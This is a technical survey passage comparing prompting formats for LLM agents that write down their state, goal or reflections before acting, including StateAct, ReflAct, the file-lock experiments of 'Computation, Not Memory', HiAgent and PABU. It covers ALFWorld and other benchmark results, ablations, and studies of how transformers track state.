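The simplest proposal for making a long history easier to use is to have the model write a short statement of its situation before every action. The model could work out everything in the statement from its prompt, but writing it down forces the model to do so and places the result directly before its next action.

ReAct agents write down the state in only some of their thoughts. StateAct, by Rozanov and Rei, gives the model a form to fill in with the state at each step. ReflAct, by Kim and colleagues, instructs the model to reflect on the state. Both need only one call to the model per step and no extra training. In the examples below, the agent has just opened cabinet 2 and seen the blue mug, and it takes the mug next in all three formats.

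| Format | What the model writes before it takes the blue mug |
|---|---|
| ReAct | I have found the blue mug. Next I need to take it. |
| StateAct | Goal: put two clean mugs in cabinet 4. Current location: cabinet 2. Current inventory: none. Thought: I have found the blue mug and need to take it. |
| ReflAct | I am at cabinet 2, holding nothing, and have found the blue mug, which is one of the two I have to wash and store. |

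The ReAct thought is about the next action. It leaves out where the agent is, what it is holding and why it wants a mug. StateAct keeps the thought and puts three lines in front of it, so the model's output at step $t$ grows from $(\tau_t, a_t)$ to

$$(g, \hat{s}_t, \tau_t, a_t),$$

where $g$ is the goal, which the model copies out unchanged every time, and $\hat{s}_t$ is its own estimate of the state. The ReflAct sentence contains much the same facts, but it also says how they bear on the goal.

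Rozanov and Rei taught the format by adding goal and state lines by hand to the example runs that ReAct agents imitate. This lengthened the examples from 352–591 words to 484–911. Where a ReAct example had no thought before an action, they wrote "None".

In ALFWorld, the state that StateAct records is only the agent's location and what it is carrying, and in WebShop it is only the open page and the selected options. After the agent stores the blue mug and walks back to the middle of the room, its StateAct lines are the same as at the start of the task: two mugs to store, middle of the room, nothing in hand. The agent can tell which mug it has already stored only from the thought or from older lines in the prompt.

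The extra lines could help because writing them makes the model reason afresh, or because they stay in the prompt as notes. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests these two explanations directly.

### StateAct with gpt-3.5

In an early result with gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, an OpenAI model from November 2023, a ReAct agent solved 64% of the ALFWorld test tasks and a StateAct agent solved 77%. The average number of steps fell from 31.49 to 19.11. Part of that drop comes from the higher success rate, because failed runs usually last much longer than successful ones.

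Rozanov and Rei obtained these figures after correcting for a quirk of ALFWorld, which accepts the command "put mug 1 in/on cabinet 4" but rejects it with a plain "in" or "on". Their program rewrote the plain versions into the accepted one. This correction alone raised ReAct from 41% to 64% and StateAct from 50% to 77%. ReAct thus gained 23 points from the correction, and the goal and state lines added another 13. An agent may therefore fail to put a mug away because of the command's syntax, even if it knows where the mug is.

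The repair also reversed one of their comparisons. StateAct had scored higher without thoughts (63%) than with them (50%), but after the repair it scored higher with them (77% against 64%). Rozanov and Rei suspect that wordy thoughts interfere when a game demands exact syntax. Writing the goal and state lines in JSON, a data format with braces and quotation marks, also lowered StateAct's score, from 77% to 59%, although the lines contained the same information. ReAct's score hardly changed. With this model, changes in punctuation could therefore matter as much as the presence of a state line.

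Rozanov and Rei also checked whether the state lines were true. They wrote a program that updates the state after each command the game accepts, so that a successful "go to fridge 1" sets the location to fridge 1, and compared its record with the model's. The model's lines were correct 88% of the time, and they were more accurate when the model also wrote thoughts and goals. However, the check covered only location and inventory, which are the easy part of the state and can be tracked with a few rules. It didn't measure whether the model knew which cabinets it had already searched.

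### Whether the goal or the state helped

With gpt-3.5, the state line seemed to matter more than the goal line. Leaving out the state lowered StateAct's success rate from 77% to 64%, while leaving out the goal lowered it only to 74%. For the 2025 revision of their paper, Rozanov and Rei tested every combination of goal, state and thought on five open models: Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The average success rates across the five models were:

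| What the model writes before acting | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Goal | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| State | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Goal and state | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Thought (ReAct) | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Goal and thought | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| State and thought | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Goal, state and thought | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

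In ALFWorld, adding the state to a ReAct thought made no difference on average, while adding the goal raised the score by seven points. A model that restated only the goal, with no thought, also did better than ReAct. Rozanov and Rei conclude that state tracking may not be the main difficulty in ALFWorld and that what matters is reminding the agent of its task. The goal was already in the prompt, so the reminder added no new information and only repeated the goal closer to the point where the model chose an action.

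Qwen2.5-7B accounts for most of StateAct's average gain over ReAct on ALFWorld. It solved 31% of the tasks when it wrote nothing before acting, 10% with ReAct thoughts and 46% with all three parts of the StateAct format. The other four models average 70% with ReAct and 73% with the full format, a difference of about five tasks per model. They average only 62% with state and thought, largely because Mistral's model dropped from 44% to 21% when it had to write its state as well as its thoughts.

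The ranking was different on WebShop, where writing the state without a thought scored best, averaging 0.31, and adding a thought lowered the average to 0.18. The gpt-3.5 agent had shown the same pattern, solving 28% of the shopping tasks when it wrote the goal and state and 17% when it also wrote thoughts. The agent has to pick the right size and colour before clicking "buy", so a line listing the options already selected is useful. Rozanov and Rei suggest that long thoughts hurt performance because WebShop's pages already contain so much text.

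TextCraft is the environment that depends most on keeping track of one's place in a recipe, and there writing down the state did help ReAct, raising its average score from 0.23 to 0.34. But writing the state without a thought did slightly worse than writing neither. In WebShop and TextCraft, each average comes from 500 runs (100 tasks for each of five models), so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

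In the abstract of the published version, from a July 2025 workshop, Rozanov and Rei report improvements over ReAct of more than 10% on ALFWorld, 30% on TextCraft and 7% on WebShop. These gains look bigger than those in the table. The TextCraft and WebShop figures match the full format's averages only as relative increases, since those averages rose by eight and two percentage points.

### The tasks of 40 to 50 steps

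Rozanov and Rei also argue that tracking the state helps an agent solve longer tasks. They sorted the ALFWorld runs by number of steps. Among runs of 40 to 50 steps, ReAct solved none of 24 and StateAct solved four of six. They conclude that tracking the state lets an agent solve tasks longer than 40 steps, which it can't do with thoughts alone.

The number of steps in a run depends on how well the agent does, so it is a poor measure of how long the task is. If an agent never finds the white mug, it keeps opening cabinets until it nears the limit of 50 steps, and its failure is counted in the last group even if the task could have been done quickly. If another agent finishes the same task in 14 steps, its success is counted in a different group. The last group therefore contains different tasks for each agent, and the weaker agent's fills up with failures. ReAct could have scored zero in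 that group even if a competent agent needed only 15 steps for every task in the test.

Fewer StateAct runs went on that long, which fits the lower average. Four StateAct runs succeeded after step 40, but that is too few to support a claim about long tasks in general.

A fair test would sort the tasks by something fixed before either agent starts. Rozanov and Rei considered using reference solutions, but noted that someone would have to write them and that it isn't clear what they should contain, since the solution depends on whether the solver already knows where the mug is or has to search for it. A rough substitute would be to count the places in the room, which the game lists in its opening description.

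### Reflecting on the state in relation to the goal

Kim and colleagues started from runs in which ReAct agents had gone wrong. In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put a clean soap bar on the countertop. It takes a soap bottle out of cabinet 1, puts it back, and then decides to look in cabinet 1 again for the soap bar. It repeats this until it fails. In another run, the agent finds a soap bar on a countertop and walks to the sink to wash it without picking it up. Once there, it tries to use a cloth it had seen in cabinet 4 but never taken.

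The same mistake turned up in ScienceWorld. An agent told to boil lead saw a cup of it on a workshop table and left for the furnace without picking it up. The plan in its thought before leaving was sensible, since the lead did have to go in the furnace, but the agent treated seeing the lead as having it.

In the countertop and lead tasks, Kim and colleagues went back to the point where the agent erred and replaced its thought with a sentence about its state and goal. Both agents then succeeded. These are chosen examples, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it applies.

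A bad thought does so much damage because the model follows its thoughts closely. Kim and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the model's choice of action,

$$H_t = -\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid c_t) \log \pi(a \mid c_t),$$

which is zero when the model is certain of one action and grows as it spreads its probability over several. Over 134 ALFWorld tasks, the average for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct thoughts. If the logarithm is the natural one, this is like going from a free choice among 3.4 actions to a free choice among 1.35.

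Lower entropy makes the agent more decisive, even when it is wrong. In a task about heating an apple, Kim and colleagues inserted different thoughts at the same step. A relevant thought concentrated the probability on suitable actions, and wrong thoughts pushed it towards unsuitable ones. Both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B solved some tasks without thoughts but failed them with thoughts.

ReflAct keeps the same loop but changes what the model writes. The ReAct instruction used by Kim and colleagues tells the model to think about its current condition and plan its future actions, while the ReflAct instruction tells it to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal". GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the thoughts in the example run as reflections. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks solved with ReAct and then with ReflAct.

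| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Jericho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 → 93.3 | 55.9 → 57.8 | 20 → 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0 → 66.4 | 37.0 → 37.0 | 15 → 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 → 60.5 | 27.5 → 33.2 | 0 → 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 81.3 → 83.6 | 53.1 → 58.8 | 10 → 20 |

Kim and colleagues report an improvement of 36.4% on ALFWorld, which is the average of the four relative gains. Most of it comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which more than doubled its score. The average gain is 13.8 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-70B completed just three more of the 134 tasks. Jericho has only 20 games, so GPT-4o's higher score there means it finished seven games instead of four.

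The agents also attempted fewer impossible actions with ReflAct, although their reflections were slightly longer than ReAct's thoughts. On ALFWorld, Kim and colleagues found that the ReflAct agent solved every task that both the ReAct agent and the agent without thoughts solved.

The two ALFWorld prompts also differ in how often the agent writes. In the ReAct example, a thought comes before only three of the six actions, while in the ReflAct example a reflection comes before all six. Some of ReflAct's gain may therefore come from writing more often. In the ScienceWorld examples, both agents write before every action, and ReflAct's lead on that benchmark was never more than six points.

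### Stating the state and relating it to the goal

Kim and colleagues tested whether the content of a reflection would help without the reflecting. They had Llama-3.1-8B state only its situation, only its goal, both, or both together with a thought about the next action. The ALFWorld success rates were:

| What Llama-3.1-8B writes | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6 |
| Goal | 20.9 |
| State | 28.4 |
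| State and goal | 29.9 |
| State, goal and next-action thought | 39.6 |
| ReAct thought | 29.1 |
| ReflAct reflection | 60.5 |

An agent that wrote down its state and then its goal performed about as well as ReAct. In ScienceWorld and Jericho, even the version with state, goal and thought did worse than ReAct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from reasoning about how the state relates to the goal. An agent might write that it is at the sink and that its goal is to put two clean mugs in cabinet 4, and still not notice that it is holding nothing to wash. It is more likely to notice if it has to write a sentence connecting its state to its goal.

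This explanation is plausible, but the test used only one small model, on which ReflAct made by far the most difference. On Llama-3.1-70B, the whole gain was three tasks, so an ablation could have shown little about what produced it.

Kim and colleagues also tried supplying the state from a separate model, WKM, which other researchers had designed to give agents knowledge about tasks and situations. Adding WKM to a ReAct agent helped, but the agent still did worse than with ReflAct. When they replaced the thought right before the action with WKM's account of the state, performance fell.

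They take this as a sign that an agent should model its state itself. A narrower reading is that a wrong state in that position is harmful, as the entropy measurements would suggest. WKM generates its description by drawing on similar situations from other runs and doesn't keep a checked record of the current run, so we can learn little from the experiment about what would happen if the description were reliably true.

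StateAct (Rozanov and Rei) and ReflAct both found that, in ALFWorld, writing only the state before each action worked no better than writing a ReAct thought. Writing the goal, state and thought together beat ReAct by about ten points in both papers. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.68 averaged over five models in StateAct, and from 29.1% to 39.6% for Llama-3.1-8B in ReflAct.

StateAct and ReflAct report different results for restating the goal. Compared with writing nothing, it gained 12 points in the StateAct experiments and lost a fraction of a point in the ReflAct ones. One possible reason is the choice of models. Even among the five models tested in StateAct, writing only a line describing the state raised Qwen2.5-7B from 31% to 57% and lowered Mistral's model from 29% to 9%, so an ablation on one model is a poor guide to another.

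### Later tests of ReflAct

Several groups have since run ReflAct as a baseline for their own methods, with mixed results. Jung and Jung (2026), in *SGG-ReflAct*, reran it on three of the original models. Their Llama-3.1-8B agent solved about 36% of the ALFWorld tasks, far below the 60.5% Kim and colleagues reported. Jung and Jung think the final goal is too distant to reflect on early in a long task. For example, an agent that hasn't found a mug yet learns little from comparing its situation with the goal of having clean mugs in a cabinet. They had the agent reflect on its current subgoal instead, and its success rate rose to 50.7%, still below the original ReflAct figure.

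In *Verify-Backtrack Loop*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that all three models they tested improved on ALFWorld. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 81.3% to 86.6%, DeepSeek-V3.2 from 84.3% to 86.6%, and GPT-4o from 85.1% to 93.3%, with the GPT-4o figures matching those in the original paper. All three also improved on ScienceWorld, by one to nine points.

The results were worse on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated phone apps. On its harder set of tasks, ReflAct raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 8.6% to 13.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 30.2% to 28.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 56.1% to 48.7%. In one task, a ReflAct agent using Qwen3.5-9B had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app, which rejected its requests because the agent hadn't logged in. The agent kept sending requests without logging in. Its reflections related its state to the final goal throughout, but the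 obstacle was an intermediate step it had missed.

*MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest results for ReflAct. With DeepSeek-V4-flash, ReflAct solved 71.6% of ALFWorld tasks, against 85.1% for ReAct and 79.9% for an agent that wrote nothing. It beat ReAct in TextCraft (78% against 67%) and ScienceWorld (13% against 5%) but did worse in WebShop (6% against 12%). Zhao and colleagues gave all their methods a shared planner prompt, so ReflAct may have run without the example reflections that Kim and colleagues wrote for it. The StateAct experiments with JSON and "in/on" showed that a change of that kind can easily shift a score by ten points.

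The models in the original experiments are now old. Rozanov and Rei used gpt-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most 32 billion parameters for most of their results, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024. The best models also now do too well on ALFWorld for it to distinguish good formats from bad ones. Kumar and colleagues found in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves nearly all of it without help.

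## Reasoning afresh versus relying on earlier notes

StateAct and ReflAct agents reason afresh at every step and also keep their earlier reasoning as notes, so we can't tell from their success rates which of the two helps. This matters in practice because old reasoning takes up a lot of room in the prompt and some chat formats already delete it.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi switched an agent's fresh reasoning and its access to its earlier reasoning on and off separately. The prompt always included the agent's earlier commands and the replies to them, so an agent without its earlier reasoning still had all the evidence it needed.

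### The file-lock task

The agent works in a simulated file system with three log files and a report. It sends one command per turn, for at most eight turns. It must move every unlocked log file into an archive folder, leave locked files alone, and make sure the report is locked at the end. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth, and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. The agent learns which file the job changed but not whether that file is now locked. It can use a turn to check.

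To work out a lock without checking, the agent has to find the last point at which its value was certain and count the flips since then. If 0 means unlocked and 1 means locked, the current value is

$$\ell_{\text{now}} = (\ell_{\text{last}} + n) \bmod 2,$$

where $\ell_{\text{last}}$ is the last certain value and $n$ is the number of flips after it. Only the parity of $n$ matters, meaning whether it is odd or even, because two flips cancel out.

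Suppose that a file called beta.log goes through the following events.

| Event | Lock on beta.log afterwards |
|---|---|
| The first message lists beta.log as unlocked | Unlocked |
| The background job flips the lock | Locked |
| The agent unlocks the file and writes "beta.log is unlocked" | Unlocked |
| The background job flips the lock again | Locked |

The note was correct when the agent wrote it but is now wrong. Counting every flip in the transcript doesn't work either, because the two flips would cancel out and leave the file unlocked, as it was at the start. The agent has to count only the flip that came after its own command. A short program that replays the transcript gets every lock right.

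### Writing new reasoning and keeping the old

Mouseli and Moayedi tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each can use the same weights either to reason before giving a command or to give it directly. The table shows the percentage of the agents' attempts to move or delete a file that broke the rule about locked files. The last column comes from longer episodes, with sixteen turns and seven flips.

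| New reasoning at each step? | What stays in the prompt from the agent's earlier turns | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-8B, sixteen turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8 | 15.2 | 28.5 |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Yes | Commands and short replies | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Yes | Commands, short replies and full reasoning | 1.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

In the eight-turn episodes, reasoning at each step lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 20.9 percentage points even when all its earlier reasoning had been removed. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The pattern for Qwen3.5-9B is similar but less certain. Reasoning at each step also helped Qwen3 models of every other size tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, lowering their rates by 11.5 to 26.4 points.

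Old reasoning was more useful in the longer episodes, where it cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Qwen3.5-9B completed the whole task in 65% of eight-turn episodes with its old reasoning and 53% without it, and it locked the report at the end more often when it had the old reasoning. The prompt included the instruction to lock the report either way, so it isn't clear what the old reasoning added. Qwen3-8B's success rate didn't change, but the model wrote only about 3,600 characters of new reasoning per turn when it could see the old, compared with 8,300 when it couldn't, probably because it was reusing some of its earlier work. The title *Computation, Not Memory* is therefore a little too strong.

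Agents that don't reason before acting benefit much more from old reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi had each model choose commands for 400 saved decisions without reasoning first. With only its old commands in the prompt, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file 21 times and Qwen3.5-9B did so 39 times. With the old reasoning included, each model did so five times. Part of this improvement came from doing less. Qwen3.5-9B made 24 permitted moves of log files when it relied on old reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh with no old reasoning in the prompt.

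Old reasoning can also help by showing the model that it is supposed to reason. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B received its history as a plain-text transcript, much as the original ReAct agents did. The model wrote almost no reasoning on 87% of turns when the transcript contained only commands, compared with 13% when it also contained the earlier reasoning. Including that reasoning also lowered the violation rate from 17.7% to 7.6%. Trimming old thoughts from a ReAct prompt to save space may therefore largely stop the agent from reasoning.

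### When a note goes out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what agents do with an outdated note. They found moments when an agent had correctly noted in a reply whether a file was locked and nothing had happened to the file since. They ran the agent's next decision twice, once with no new event and once with an announcement that the background job had just changed the file's lock status. In the 75 cases per model shown here, the agent had noted that the file was unlocked, and the announced change locked it. Each cell gives the number of cases in which the agent tried to move or delete the file, first without the change and then with it.

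| How the agent decides | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No new reasoning, notes removed | 10 → 10 | 32 → 20 |
| No new reasoning, notes kept | 36 → 31 | 33 → 17 |
| New reasoning, notes removed | 36 → 19 | 46 → 13 |
| New reasoning, notes kept | 52 → 21 | 40 → 1 |

Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly acted on its note as if the flip had not happened. It was safer without the note, choosing the locked file 10 times instead of 31. With new reasoning, both models responded to the flip. Qwen3-8B responded most strongly when it also had its notes, perhaps because a note supplies the last certain value and the model only has to apply the flip.

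Outdated notes also made agents miss actions they were allowed to take. In another 75 cases, the note listed the file as locked, but it had since been unlocked. Qwen3-8B moved the file in 9 cases when it relied on its notes and in 19 when it also reasoned. Qwen3.5-9B never moved it when relying on its notes, but did so in 8 cases when it also reasoned.

Even when it reasoned afresh, Qwen3-8B chose a locked file 21 times. In all 21 cases, the job had already toggled that file's lock earlier in the episode. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. These are parity mistakes, meaning errors about whether the number of toggles is odd or even, and numbering the announcements made them less common.

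### What the reasoning has to contain

The benefit of new reasoning could come from its content or just from the extra text before the command. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied what came immediately before the command. The table gives the number of attempts on locked files out of all attempts to move or delete a file.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
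|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the model's reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning the model wrote in a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning for this prompt | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

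Dots didn't help, and reasoning about another set of files didn't lower either model's error rate per attempt. Surprisingly, the accurate table lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule while the agents made more than twice as many attempts. Over the same 400 prompts, Qwen3-8B broke the rule 32 times with the table and 21 times without it, while Qwen3.5-9B's count barely changed (20 with the table and 21 without).

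Both models could read the table, and when the researchers asked about a lock directly, they distinguished locked from unlocked files almost perfectly. But the table made Qwen3-8B check locks less often (18 times instead of 155) and send more move commands (148 instead of 79), some of them for files that the table listed as locked. Agents have similarly ignored an accurate task checklist. The agents given the table could not reason after reading it, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a table and new reasoning together would do better than reasoning alone.

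The errors in the main experiment also suggest that the agent often had the correct state in its prompt but failed to apply the rule to it. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it tried to move locked log files 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the last explicit value in the transcript was "locked" and no flip had followed, so the agent didn't need to work out any parity to avoid the mistake. Most of the fall from 22.8% to about 2% therefore comes from applying the rule to a known fact, and the experiment with outdated notes is better evidence about state tracking.

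This fits what Kim and colleagues found with ReflAct, where stating the situation and the goal side by side helped much less than writing a sentence that connected them. Mouseli and Moayedi found further support by swapping reasoning between pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether one file started out locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had the reasoning it wrote for that version, but it tried to in 43 of them when given its reasoning from the unlocked version, despite the evidence in the transcript that the file was locked.

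Changing only the explicit statements about whether the file was locked in finished reasoning had almost no effect on whether the agents moved it. In one edited example, the reasoning listed alpha.log as unlocked but still concluded that the agent shouldn't touch it, and the agent left it alone. The models seem to follow the plan at the end of their reasoning more than the facts they list before it.

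### Why written steps add computation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so it can carry out at most 36 successive rounds of computation before it has to produce a token. It can do a great deal in parallel within each round, but it can't add rounds for a harder question.

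A model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it produces is fed back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on it. With $L$ layers and $m$ written tokens, the model can chain up to about $L \times m$ dependent steps. Rezaee and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that transformers can solve inherently serial problems if they can write as many intermediate tokens as they need. Dots that a researcher inserts don't extend the chain, because they don't carry intermediate results from one pass to the next.

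This can't be the whole explanation for the file-lock results, because parity doesn't need a long chain. A network can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) note in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a fixed number of layers is enough for this, however many flips there are. The same holds for tracking the order of three objects through a series of swaps, as in the LinearWorld puzzle. For five or more objects, the known constructions need more layers as the sequence gets longer. A 36-layer model should therefore have no trouble with three flips, and its failures must come from what it learned to do.

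Li, Guo and Andreas trained small language models on a million sequences, each with 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the current order after every rearrangement. The researchers read out the models' internal activations and replaced some of them to see when the answer changed. They found no evidence that the models applied the rearrangements one at a time, as a person would.

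Some of the models instead combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are four rearrangements in order, this method uses the fact that

$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4).$$

After $k$ layers of combining, the model has computed the joint effect of up to $2^k$ rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100. The intermediate results describe changes rather than states. With locks, the model would combine "flip, flip" into "no change" before determining whether the file started locked.

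The other models first computed parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, in their early layers. Parity rules out half the possible final orders, and the models then used the pairing method to choose among the rest. They tended to do worse on sequences of unfamiliar length than the models that used pairing alone. Which method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes on the order of the training examples.

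Unlike these models, which had a lot of practice on a single puzzle, the models in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had ordinary language training. The study examined their internal activations as they processed short texts about objects in seven boxes. The texts put objects into boxes, removed them or moved them, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At that point, a simple classifier could read the contents of box 1 from CodeLlama-13B's activations with close to 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 30% for the locations of all the objects mentioned. The model gathered the information for one box after the text asked about that box, rather than keeping a running record of them all.

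This shortcut causes some odd mistakes. Tang and colleagues found that the models handle removal by marking the object as gone, without properly tying the mark to a box. If boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill and someone removes the one from box 0, the model may also omit the pill when asked about box 3. CodeLlama-13B did this in 56% of tests and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. They also found that a more precise signal, tied to the box, fades as the list of operations grows. They suggest that written reasoning helps by breaking the job into stretches short enough that the signal lasts. That would explain why it helps even on problems that don't need a long chain of computation, but they did not test this explanation.

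Qwen3-8B's answers about locks also suggest that it looks up facts better than it updates them. Mouseli and Moayedi scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without reasoning, the model scored 0.99 when the lock had not been flipped since its value was last written. After an odd number of flips, it scored 0.28, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to repeat the old value. Its own reasoning raised this score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 after an odd number of flips, with or without reasoning. Reasoning made that model more careful with files whose lock had changed, but apparently not much better at working out the new value.

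### Other models and other tasks

The file-lock results come from two small models by one developer on one artificial task, and the choice of model matters a great deal. In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on multi-turn tasks using software tools. They deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns but kept the actions and results. The success rates of three Qwen3 models changed by at most 3.1 percentage points, while Baichuan-M2-32B's fell from 51.8% to 0.5% and GLM-Z1-9B's from 19.2% to 2.7%.

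Qwen3-32B is as large as the Baichuan model and was unaffected, so size doesn't explain the difference. Training might, because Qwen3's standard chat format removes old reasoning, and these models may have learned to work without it. They can still need more tool calls when it is removed. In one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded both times but needed 6 tool calls with its old reasoning and 410 without it.

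Even for Qwen3-8B the evidence is mixed. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, used the same family of tasks and found that keeping old reasoning improved the model's score by roughly 3–5%. They also found that results on these tasks could shift by up to about 3% with the random seed and by 6–8% with the transcript's layout, so details of the set-up could hide or reverse any effect on this model. By contrast, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) reports that keeping old reasoning in a set of conversation tasks lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average score on three of four measures.

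To judge whether an agent still needs its earlier reasoning, it may be more useful to know whether its conclusions are recorded elsewhere than which model it uses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 long tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. After each step, their program split the new reasoning into blocks and deleted the roughly 80% whose wording was most predictable to a second model. The average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent read about a quarter fewer tokens.

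They then checked whether the agent had recorded the plans and intermediate conclusions from its reasoning anywhere else. When some of these existed only in the reasoning, their measure of later rework, such as deriving a result again or making a new plan, was 67.3%. It was 36.2% when the agent had put them into code, a file or a tool's output. In a controlled test, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but clearing the reasoning after the agent had saved the relevant code made no difference.

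By that standard, old reasoning is of little use in the file-lock task, because the agent can work out every lock again from the transcript. It matters more for the expense claim in *OSWORLD 2.0*, where an agent that kept the daily allowances only in its reasoning would have to find the company's rules and read them again if it lost that reasoning.

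## Tracking the stage of the task

An agent can safely drop its old reasoning if it has saved the conclusions somewhere else. In some designs, the agent also drops most of its old actions and observations. It keeps a short statement of the stage it has reached, such as "blue mug stored, now find the white one", and whatever it needs for that stage. Once the blue mug is in cabinet 4, it doesn't matter how many cupboards the agent opened to find it.

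A stage is also much easier to describe than the whole environment. The kitchen contains dozens of doors and objects, but the errand has only a few stages, and the same stages apply in any other kitchen.

### Summarising finished subgoals

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, divide the agent's history by subgoal. The model names a subgoal, such as "wash the blue mug", and then chooses actions to reach it. When it judges that the subgoal is complete, it names the next one. A separate call to the model then condenses the finished part of the history into one line, which also states whether the agent met the subgoal. During subgoal $n$, the agent's memory is

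$$m_t = (g_0, s_0, \ldots, g_{n-1}, s_{n-1}, g_n, a_{n,0}, o_{n,1}, \ldots),$$

where each $g_i$ is a subgoal and each $s_i$ is the summary that replaced its actions and observations. Only the current subgoal still has its full details.

The agent can recover old details with a retrieval command. In an example run that Hu and colleagues wrote for the prompt, the agent is changing a tyre and tries to loosen a nut called "nuts2". The game rejects the action, and the summary records only that the action was invalid. The agent retrieves the full record of that subgoal, gets a list of valid actions from the game, and finds that the nut is called "nuts1".

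Hu and colleagues tested HiAgent on five environments from AgentBoard, a collection of tests for agents. They used gpt-4-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and limited each run to 30 steps. The baseline agent kept its full history and wrote no thoughts or subgoals. The progress rate is the share of a task's goal conditions that the agent fulfilled. Each cell gives the percentage for the baseline and then for HiAgent.

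| Environment | Task | Success rate | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Stack blocks in a given order | 30 → 60 | 35 → 80 |
| Gripper | Carry balls between rooms | 50 → 50 | 88 → 86 |
| Tyreworld | Change a car tyre | 10 → 60 | 39 → 76 |
| Barman | Mix cocktails | 10 → 30 | 18 → 41 |
| Jericho | Play text adventures | 5 → 10 | 14 → 30 |
| Average | | 21 → 42 | 39 → 63 |

HiAgent doubled the average success rate, raised the progress rate by 23.94 points, and took 3.8 fewer steps per task. Its prompts were also 35% shorter. In Gripper, it halved the prompt length without changing the success rate.

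The baseline wrote nothing before acting, so some of HiAgent's gain could come from writing subgoals rather than from hiding old history. To test this, Hu and colleagues ran an agent in Tyreworld that wrote subgoals but kept its full history. It solved 40% of the tasks, compared with 10% for the baseline and 60% for HiAgent, so most of the improvement came without hiding any history. The Tyreworld success rates are all multiples of 10%, which would fit a test of ten tasks, so the remaining 20 points may be two tasks. *Beyond Memory* (2026) reports that with newer models, HiAgent helps in some environments and hurts in others.

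### A belief built around progress

In PABU, short for "progress-aware belief update", Jiang and colleagues remove more of the history and train the model to work without it. HiAgent keeps a line for every finished subgoal, but a PABU agent keeps only the current stage. Its belief at step $n$ is

$$b_n = [q, p_n, \mathcal{A}_{att}, \mathcal{A}_{available}, \mathcal{O}_{saved}],$$

whose parts are, in order, the request, the current stage in words, the actions tried during this stage, the actions now possible and the saved observations. The prompt always includes the latest observation as well.

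In one of their ALFWorld examples, the agent has to clean a knife and put it on the dining table. It has just opened cabinet 3, and its belief is as follows:

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Clean a knife and put it on the dining table |
| Progress | Find the knife |
| Latest observation | Cabinet 3 is open and contains a dish sponge |
| Saved observations | None |
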